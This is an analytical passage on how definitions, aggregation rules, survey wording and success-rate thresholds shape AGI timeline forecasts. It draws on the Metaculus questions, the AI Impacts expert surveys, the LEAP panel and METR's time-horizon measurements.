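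The remaining task, the game, is the clearest gap. Finishing the first level isn't enough, because a player can do that after visiting only 15 of the 24 rooms, as the map in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) shows. Programs built specifically for exploration can't take the SAT, but they do sometimes reach every room. In *TopoExplore* (2026), a new exploration method reached the last room in 60% of runs and an older one, Go-Explore, in 62%. Successful runs took a median of 43 million and 42 million frames respectively. The 100 hours allowed is 21.6 million frames at the Atari's 60 frames a second, so these runs typically took about twice the limit.

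General-purpose models have had trouble learning games through practice. For Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers benchmark*, researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play a card game 10 or 30 times, gave them the rulebook and encouraged them to take notes. The models showed almost no improvement and stayed far below an expert human's score of 20 out of 21. Developers have since replaced all three models, and the benchmark uses a card game rather than an Atari game, but both kinds of game test the same kind of ability.

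A system that has done three of the four tasks may therefore be further from meeting the milestone than it sounds. If each task had an independent median wait of five years, the median wait for all four would be 13 years. Once three were done, the median wait for the last would still be five years. Somebody also has to run the tests and announce the result, and a company with a capable model may see little reason to do so.

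### Where the two Metaculus estimates stand

Metaculus also has a harder question, about the first "general" AI system rather than the first "weakly general" one. A copy on the forecasting site Manifold, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, reproduces part of the criteria. A single system again has to meet every criterion. The Turing test lasts two hours, the judges try to expose the machine, and participants can send images and audio. The system must also complete a complex manual task, which requires robotics. The tasks need only be possible for "at least some humans", whereas the weaker question's standard is the typical college graduate.

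| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Latest reading in 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

These figures are medians. In the latest Metaculus reading, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026, which has already passed, to November 2029.

The forecast date for the weaker question has moved a great deal since the question opened. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026* traced it from about 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later. That last date was too early. Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the estimate moved eight months later, while the one for the harder question moved slightly earlier. The dates alone can't show why, but this would make sense if forecasters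 had come to think that the weaker question depended on one awkward clause, so that progress on the other requirements wouldn't bring its date closer.

### Eight out of ten, most, and the average

Other rules allow a few failures. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* gives the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus donates $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage donates $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Using ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

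Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning the bet is about 91%. If the tasks were independent and equally likely to be achieved, he would need an 89% chance on each task under the eight-out-of-ten rule, and 99% if all ten were required. Brundage, the optimist, and his sceptical opponent agree that eight out of ten would be strong evidence that AI is general.

*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a grid in place of a single threshold. The grid rates systems on generality, which is either narrow or general, and on performance, which rises from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A chess program, for example, can be narrow and superhuman. Sarma and colleagues note that the framework also covers autonomy. For a general rating, a system has to reach the level on *most* cognitive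 tasks, so a "competent" general system may still be very bad at some of them. If "most" means six out of ten, the median wait in the earlier example is 5.7 years.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, uses an average instead. It defines AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests AI systems in ten domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and perception, with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to a score out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

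GPT-5 got those 57 points despite scoring zero for storing new long-term memories. An average doesn't show this, because points in any domain count the same as points in any other. A system could have full marks in nine domains, remember nothing from one day to the next, and score 90%, though few employers would want a colleague with that memory. Under an "all" rule, the zero alone would mean the milestone had not been met. A geometric mean would give an overall score of zero, because it multiplies the ten scores together before taking the tenth root.

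The average and the "all" rule agree at a score of 100, because each domain contributes at most 10 points and only a system with full marks in every domain can reach 100. They can give different answers when someone treats 90 as close to the milestone, or extrapolates. A straight line from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to GPT-5's in August 2025 reaches 90 in spring 2028 and 100 in early 2029. A model could stay on that line as far as 90 without any improvement in memory storage. The last 10 points would then depend entirely on memory storage, about which the line provides no evidence.

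### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In 2026 OpenAI claimed that the AGI era had begun. Live Science asked in the headline of *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* whether the company's GPT-6 Astra model had really demonstrated general intelligence. Yes and no are both defensible answers, partly because the two sides can use different rules for combining results across tasks.

The case for "yes" rests on breadth. OpenAI's charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work". Under a "most" rule, a failure at an old video game hardly matters, and people aren't expected to be good at everything either. Sarma and colleagues describe frontier systems as competent in coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, unlike the narrow systems of a decade earlier. People who think current methods are sufficient see that breadth as a sign that the models have learned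 something general.

The word "most" is imprecise. As Sarma and colleagues say, the definition leaves open which tasks qualify and how many are enough. The answer could depend on whether tasks are counted or weighted by their value, and on whether physical work is included. Without an agreed list of tasks, someone can be fairly sure that AI has passed the halfway mark but have no way to demonstrate it.

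Those who answer "no" can point to specific gaps, such as the memory deficit that Hendrycks and colleagues found, the failure to improve at a game over 30 attempts, and the trouble with unfamiliar tasks and inconsistent reasoning over many steps that Sarma and colleagues mention. They are applying an "all" rule, at least for abilities that every healthy adult has. This rule is easier to apply, because one clear failure is enough to justify a "no". But the failures have to be current, and the game and memory results come from models that developers have since replaced, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Astra has the same gaps.

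The sceptics seem to have the better argument if "general" means having no large gaps in ability, and OpenAI has a serious argument if "general" means being useful across most paid intellectual work. If the two sides agreed on a rule, they would know which facts to look for, though they would still disagree about some of them, such as how much paid intellectual work current models can do without help.

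A forecast can't be graded on all of its conditions if it lists none. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* grades a prediction with several conditions on all of them, instead of the easiest one, and by that standard gave the previous year's ten predictions two hits, five partial hits and three misses. But the last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that this is the only one of the nine without a definition.

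Some forecasters avoid the difficulty by predicting what people will say. Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would claim, within 30 days of GPT-5's release, that the model was AGI, and settled the question as "No". Whether OpenAI made that claim is much easier to judge than whether GPT-5 was AGI, though it measures a company's choice of words.

### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

In an April 2026 review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates reflects different definitions and targets, but that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. The Metaculus questions are a partial test of this, because forecasters on one site are answering two versions of the same question.

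In the latest reading, switching from the weaker definition to the stronger one moves the median by a little over three years. Under the stronger definition alone, the middle half of the forecast runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a spread of eight and a half years, which is wider than the gap between the two medians. The comparison is imperfect because the spread includes each forecaster's own uncertainty as well as disagreement between forecasters. The two definitions are also fairly similar, and both use an "all" rule. Surveys with definitions that differ more have produced a gap of 69 years between medians.

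A narrower target gives a better test of how much disagreement remains. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar award, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or more, and another quarter at around 30% or less. They could have disagreed a little over how much human help to allow, but hardly enough to explain a gap of 50 points. More likely, they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. Sarma and colleagues write that the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether developers can reach AGI by scaling up existing methods, which a definition of AGI can't resolve.

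The evidence therefore supports their claim if "much" means a large share, but it doesn't show that definitions explain most of the disagreement. A list of AGI dates can't settle that question, as the ten-task example shows. Two people who both expect a five-year median for each task will differ by 15 years if one defines AGI as any five tasks and the other as all ten. Two people who both require all ten will differ by 19.5 years if one expects five-year medians and the other expects ten-year medians. Someone who saw only their AGI dates couldn't tell which gap came from definitions and which from forecasts. Asking for a date for each task, then applying the same rule to everyone's answers, would distinguish the two causes.

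## How survey wording moves the predicted date

The 69-year gap between medians comes from a single survey. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues when machines would outperform people at everything. The survey randomly assigned each researcher a question about either tasks or occupations. The two groups should therefore have held much the same views about AI, so a large difference between their answers must come from the wording or from the questions around it.

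### Every task and all occupations

The larger group, 1,714 people, estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other 774 estimated the date of "full automation of labor" (FAOL), which applies the same standard to every *occupation*. Both groups read instructions to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption."

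Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, along with the results of two earlier rounds.

| Survey | Every task (HLMI) | All occupations (FAOL) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
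| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The FAOL date is also less stable. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 48 years closer, while the HLMI date moved 13.

AI Impacts, the research project that runs the surveys, held another round in December 2024. The title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". However, the forecast for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, moved later. The 2023 respondents had said 27 years, or 2050, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the new round's median as about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one such problem in September 2026.

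### Why the two dates don't fit together

An occupation can be described as one large task, such as "do this surgeon's job for a year". If machines can do every task, they can then do every occupation, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could easily arrive earlier, because there are many tasks that nobody does for a living. For any year t:

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The survey answers break this rule by a wide margin. The FAOL forecast reached 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2116. A simple curve through those two points, 1 − 2^(−t/93) with t in years after 2023, gives FAOL a chance of about 16% by 2047, the year in which the HLMI forecast reaches 50%. Coherent answers would have given FAOL at least a 50% chance by then.

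This comparison is more reliable than the 69-year gap. About half the respondents gave probabilities only for fixed dates, usually no more than 50 years ahead, so the researchers had to extend their curves a long way to reach 2116. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting and combining the curves both require judgement calls. But 2073 is within the range that people were asked about, and the simple curve still gives FAOL only a 31% chance by then. Giving both questions equal weight produces a combined median of about 2073, decades away from either group's answer.

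Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so this can happen without any individual being inconsistent. The inconsistency is between the averages of two random groups from the same pool of experts, and it means that the researchers' grade as forecasters depends on which question the judge picks. If machines can do every task and every occupation by 2047, the HLMI forecast of 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and the FAOL forecast of 16% gets about 0.7. If machines can do neither by then, the scores are 0.25 and 0.03.

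Most people who cite the survey give only the HLMI date. The organisers also did so in 2022, before they had analysed the FAOL answers, but AI Impacts warned that the figure was probably lower than an overall estimate would be.

### Four explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They and others have suggested several explanations, some of which fit the rest of the survey answers better.

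One possible explanation is that people answered the FAOL question as if it were about adoption. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a state of the economy, and the organisers listed this possibility in their 2024 preprint because of their experience testing the questions. Even specialists make this mistake. A long review by Sarma and colleagues describes the FAOL estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which is the opposite of what respondents were told. A researcher filling in a questionnaire could misread the question in the same way.

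The adoption reading is an odd forecast, however, because it implies that employers would keep paying people for about 70 years to do work that machines could do better and for less. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, doubts that researchers expect this, especially since AI systems would be doing the AI research for two human generations in the meantime. Licensing rules and customers' preferences could delay adoption in some occupations, but 70 years is a long delay to expect in all of them. Respondents may have read the question this way without working out what their answer implied.

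Other answers count against the suggestion that people thought of tasks as mental work and of occupations as including physical work. Respondents expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, sooner than they expected it to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper (19 years) or prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years). Respondents in the FAOL group also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. If they had seen manual skill as the main obstacle, they would presumably have named plumbers more often, but the most common categories were computing and mathematics (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners, who include surgeons (56).

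The third explanation is that the FAOL group gave later dates because they allowed for a war or some other catastrophe halting research. That would be reasonable, since only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption". But to bring a 50% chance by 2047 down to 16%, disruption would have to prevent about two thirds of the cases in which full automation would otherwise have arrived by then. The median respondent put the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent, at 5% or 10% depending on the question. Other disasters would add to that, but hardly enough to reach two thirds. The FAOL group would also have had to notice that the assumption was missing, though they had never seen a version of the question that included it.

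The examples people saw first are a more promising explanation. Before the HLMI question, respondents estimated dates for four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. They expected 33 of the 39 to be feasible within ten years. If the four were drawn evenly from the list, about half of the respondents would have seen none of the six harder tasks. The FAOL group considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would take even longer to automate. So when the HLMI group read "every task", they may have pictured many more tasks like folding laundry, while the FAOL group had just been thinking about the hardest job they could name.

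Two of the survey's other results support this. Respondents dated the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than any of the 39 tasks, and therefore later than HLMI, although an AI that could do "every task" could surely do AI research. They also dated a Millennium Prize solution to 2050, three years after HLMI. That comparison is weaker, because few of the HLMI group saw the mathematics item and some of these problems may be beyond human workers too. Many respondents seem to have taken "every task" to mean every short, well-specified task. An occupation also involves deciding what to do next and dealing with whatever goes wrong.

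A survey question can use the word "profession" and still get dates in this century. In a survey from 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, used the looser definition of HLMI, which requires only most professions, and got a median date between 2040 and 2050. They asked different people, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that much of the delay in answers to the FAOL question comes from requiring *all* occupations and from respondents' search for the last one to be automated.

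Researchers could use the survey data to test further whether examples matter. Each person saw four randomly chosen tasks, so if examples do matter, people who saw hard tasks should have given later HLMI dates than people who saw easy ones. Asking some respondents both questions would show whether they still expect occupations to take decades longer when they see the two definitions together.

Grace argues in *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. The design deserves credit for including more than the HLMI question. With that question alone, the survey would have produced a single date, and nobody would have learned how much it depended on the wording.

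### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers also randomised how they asked for the forecast, without changing the capability description. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely, and the other half gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 50 years.

In 2023, the median forecast was 17 years away (2040) among people who supplied years and 34 years away (2057) among people who supplied probabilities. Earlier rounds had a gap of around 20 years in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 therefore combines answers from two groups whose medians are 17 years apart.

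Question format can't explain the difference between HLMI and FAOL, because both questions were asked in both formats. The effect of format measures how much the answers move when the event is exactly the same. Switching from tasks to occupations moves the date about four times as far as switching formats does.

Wording has had a larger effect than either of these on another question about AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of human extinction from AI. People who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. People who answered in odds, after seeing example odds for rare events such as lightning strikes, gave a median of 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. AI researchers are more used to numbers than the average graduate, and participants who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher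 figures, so researchers' answers might not have differed as much. But when answers can vary this much with the wording, a reader can infer very little from them about what people believe.

### Unpacking a category, and equal shares

Psychologists have studied how descriptions affect probabilities for decades. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed *support theory* in 1994. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", written s, which is the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

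s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

When people see a description broken into its parts, they think of evidence they would otherwise have missed, and the total support usually goes up. Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group put the chance of "natural causes" at 58% on average. Another group estimated the same category in three parts, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%.

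The FAOL group saw "all occupations" partly unpacked into truck drivers, surgeons and so on. A death counts as natural if *any* of the listed causes applies, but full automation requires *every* occupation to be automated, so each occupation named is another way for FAOL to fail. The list therefore unpacks the event "some occupation still needs people", and support theory implies that this event should seem more likely once people have thought of examples. That makes the predicted date later, as the organisers found. If the list had unpacked full automation itself, support theory would have implied an earlier date.

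The size of the effect is harder to judge. The chance of failure by 2047 is 50% in the HLMI forecast and about 84% in the FAOL forecast, or 1.7 times as high. In the experiment on causes of death, the factor was about 1.3 for natural causes and about 1.7 for unnatural ones. But the experiment's factors come from adding up separate estimates, which usually has a stronger effect than mentioning a few examples and then asking for one overall figure. The HLMI group had also just seen four examples. Support theory predicts the observed gap only if we also assume that occupations bring more serious obstacles to mind than tasks do. That assumption is plausible, but without it the theory would also have been consistent with a gap in the other direction.

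In a related effect called *partition dependence*, people dividing probability among several options seem to start from equal shares and adjust too little, so their answer depends on how many options the question lists. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named groups of causes and a seventh for "all other problems", which received 7.8% of the total. Another version left out three named groups that had received about 39% between them, so "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen argued in 2005 that the pull towards equal shares largely explains results like this one.

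Partition dependence doesn't predict a gap between HLMI and FAOL, because both groups faced the same list of dates or the same list of probabilities. It could help explain the gap between the two formats, since only one of them lists dates, but it can account for at most part of that gap. Dates of 10, 20 and 50 years divide the future into four periods, so equal shares would put 25% in each and 50% within 20 years. If people really expected HLMI in 17 years, a pull towards equal shares could move their median to 18 or 19 years, but it couldn't move it past 20 to reach 34.

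### Jobs at risk, by occupation and by task

Economists faced the same choice of units when they estimated how many jobs machines could take over. In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They trained a statistical model on those labels and nine characteristics of each occupation, such as how much it relies on persuasion or finger dexterity. The model assigned a probability of automation to each of 702 occupations, and Frey and Osborne counted everyone in an occupation at 70% or above as at high risk.

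This method treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks, for example, a 98% probability of automation. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected in a 2016 OECD study that only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. From a survey in which workers described their own tasks, they estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a separate probability for each worker. This put about 9% of US jobs at high risk.

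The difference between 47% and 9% comes partly from different data. In a 2017 follow-up, Arntz and colleagues did both calculations on the same data and got 38% by occupation and 9% by individual job, so the finer grain alone lowered the estimate by 29 percentage points.

Much of that drop may come from the 70% threshold. In a group of 100 workers, for example, half might be in an occupation with a 90% probability of automation and half in one with 10%. Rated by occupation, 50% of them are at high risk. If rating each worker's tasks instead moves the first half to 65% and the second half to 35%, the average probability is still 50%, but nobody is at high risk. The share of jobs above a threshold can therefore fall sharply even if the expected number of automatable jobs hasn't changed.

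Two later estimates were higher than 9%. A 2018 OECD study by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini put 14% of jobs in 32 countries at high risk of automation and a further 32% at a risk between 50% and 70%. In 2017 the accounting firm PwC, which also used data on individual workers but a different model, estimated 38% for the United States. So the choice between occupations and tasks explains a lot, but two teams that both look at tasks can still produce very different estimates.

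*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI performs the tasks instead of asking experts to guess. Experienced workers made over 60,000 evaluations of AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, which were based on the US government's catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the success rate on most text-based tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030, at a quality that is just good enough. The improvement was broad and gradual, with few sudden jumps in particular kinds of task.

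These figures are much better evidence about current AI than anything Frey and Osborne had. But they don't convert into a share of jobs at risk, because the study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt, and a job also depends on how its tasks fit together. With a 90% success rate, a worker might hand over nine tasks in ten, or might have to check all ten because nobody knows which one will fail.

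Switching from occupations to tasks made automation look less imminent in the study by the economists Arntz and colleagues, but it moved the predicted date 69 years closer in AI Impacts' expert survey. Neither unit is inherently biased towards optimism. Breaking a bookkeeper's job into tasks draws attention to the client meetings that a label like "bookkeeper" hides. In the survey, the question about occupations drew more attention to obstacles, because respondents had to search for the hardest occupation, while the tasks on the list were mostly easy. In both cases, automation seemed further off under the description that made people think about obstacles.

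### The LEAP panel's scenarios and its AGI dates

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In its first round, in 2025, the panel considered slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for the end of 2030, each combining many capabilities. The slow scenario included AI that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, AI songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's, and household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes.

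Critics objected that the slow scenario was already ambitious and that the survey offered no slower option. Forecasters on Metaculus, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect household robots of this kind until mid-2032. A panellist who expected very little progress still had to choose "slow". An organiser replied that respondents were picking the *best match*, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. That is a fair defence of the question's logic, but partition dependence is a reason to worry about how the options affected the answers. With three options, equal shares are 33% each. A fourth option for "slower than slow" would probably have drawn some probability away from the faster scenarios, even though the original three already covered it.

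Each panellist must also decide how to weigh the parts of a bundle. By 2030, AI might far exceed the slow scenario in software while robots fall short of it, and the instructions allowed for this by asking which scenario fit best overall.

The organisers made a more serious mistake in reporting the answers. They asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the announcement presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid" and 77% for "moderate". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that AI transforms the world and everybody votes for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody does. Both have good reason to answer 23%, but the first expert gives the rapid scenario no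 chance of winning the vote.

The organisers accepted the point and corrected the text. In the corrected version of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert predicts that 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The organisers made the same change to the report. One organiser defended predicted votes as a way to settle questions that have no objective answer. That is reasonable, but the result still has to be reported as a predicted vote share.

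LEAP asked about AGI in its eighth round, in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system could cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. This time, panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then separately gave the year in which this would happen, assuming that it does.

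In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that the panel would reach agreement on AGI before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. The median superforecaster gave 80% and 2047. Because the dates assume agreement, an expert who holds both median views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), not 50%. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the conditional probability has to be 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the overall median is around 2057.

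LEAP's definition of AGI should be easier to meet than the survey's definition of HLMI. It excludes physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and lets the system cost up to five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI must cost less than a person. Yet LEAP's experts gave a date of 2050, three years later than the date AI researchers gave for HLMI in 2023, even though the experts had seen two and a half more years of rapid progress. The panels differ, and a majority of LEAP's members might take some time to agree that a system qualifies, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording is responsible. But the LEAP question lists occupations, sets a standard for each and requires agreement that the standards have been met, which gives people more ways to imagine AI falling short.

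The definition also varies within the institute's article. A footnote describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks. This standard is higher than the 90th percentile and less precise about the share of tasks, so a reader who takes the footnote as the definition will apply the 2050 date to a different system.

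## Where the pass mark is set

A capability forecast can set its pass mark at beating a 90th-percentile professional or the best human, and at succeeding half the time or every time. AI systems usually improve by degrees, so the success rate on a task might rise from 50% to 80% to 95% over several years. The forecast is judged as a yes or a no, so the date it comes true depends on the pass mark.

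### Success rate and task length

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measurements of this kind. It gives models about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is predicted to complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this length stands for difficulty. AI agents usually finish a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

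Models do better on short tasks than on long ones, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results. In a technical note, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β is the steepness of the curve. Solving for the length that goes with a success rate p gives:

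horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A flatter curve makes it shorter still. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) relays METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 5.5 between them implies a β of about 0.8. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the two horizons were about 12 hours and a little over one hour.

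A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So GPT-5 could do about two thirds of these tasks if one success is enough, but only one third if it has to succeed every time. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably.

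### From reliability to months

The gap between two pass marks can be converted into calendar time by counting doublings. Going from 25 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes takes 2.45 doublings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's report of 20 November, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, so the gap is about nine months. With the long-run doubling time of 196 days that METR (2026) reported in January, the gap is 16 months.

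The table extends the calculation to other marks using GPT-5's curve, assuming that horizons keep doubling at a steady rate and that the curve keeps its steepness.

| Pass mark | GPT-5's horizon | Delay after the 50% mark, 3.6-month doubling | Delay, 196-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.8 hours | 7 months earlier | 13 months earlier |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | – | – |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 9 months | 16 months |
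| 90% | 9 minutes | 14 months | 25 months |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 19 months | 34 months |
| 99% | 30 seconds | 29 months | 52 months |

The last rows are rough. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

The 80% row can be compared with what happened. GPT-5 was the first model that METR measured above two hours at 50%, in August 2025. At 80%, the longest horizon was still only an hour and a half on 20 April 2026, and METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on 8 May. The forecast "AI can do two-hour software tasks" therefore came true in August 2025 at one mark and in May 2026 at the other, nine months apart. (The close match is partly luck, since the dates also depend on when METR gets round to testing a model.)

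The pass mark can decide whether a forecast came true, as well as when. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* included a curve of time horizons that rose faster than an exponential. A commenter on tdo's post read it as predicting a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. That prediction failed by a wide margin. But by then METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about five hours at 50% success, so someone who remembered only "four-hour tasks by the end of 2025" could fairly count the prediction as correct.

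The gap between the 50% and 80% marks also depends on the fitted curve. Models sometimes fail at very easy tasks, and those failures flatten the whole curve. When METR refitted the Opus 4.6 results as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. At the 3.6-month doubling time, this cuts the gap from about a year to less than eight months.

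Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks in the range from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The 90% and 95% horizons in the table fall in that range, which is another reason not to take them literally.

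The doubling time seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's completion times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the recent rate.

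### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

In the same spring 2026 round that covered AGI, LEAP also asked its panel about the 80% horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute reported these medians:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of an 8-hour horizon at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR published the Mythos Preview result three days before the survey closed. It was already above the public's median for the end of the year. The experts' median was only 10% higher than the result, a gap that would close in about two weeks at a 3.6-month doubling time. All three groups had expected the horizon to take eight months to roughly double from an hour and a half, but it took less than three weeks. A median forecast should be too low half the time, so this one result doesn't show that the panel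 was badly calibrated. But the panel's median was far too low if horizons kept growing after May.

The forecasts for an eight-hour horizon also look too slow. Getting there from 3 hours 6 minutes takes 1.4 doublings, which would happen in October 2026 at the recent rate or at the end of January 2027 at the long-run rate. Both dates are well before the superforecasters' forecast of 2028.

Those dates assume METR keeps measuring the same thing, but it has changed its tasks. The old set had very few long tasks, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The November report added harder tasks, on which public models reach up to 27 hours at 50%. If the ratio between the two marks were the same as GPT-5's, 27 hours at 50% would mean about 5 hours at 80%. With Opus 4.6's ratio, it would mean about 2.5 hours, which is less than Mythos Preview scored on the old tasks. So AI probably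 hasn't reached 8 hours at 80% on the new tasks, and a judge would have to decide which set LEAP's question refers to.

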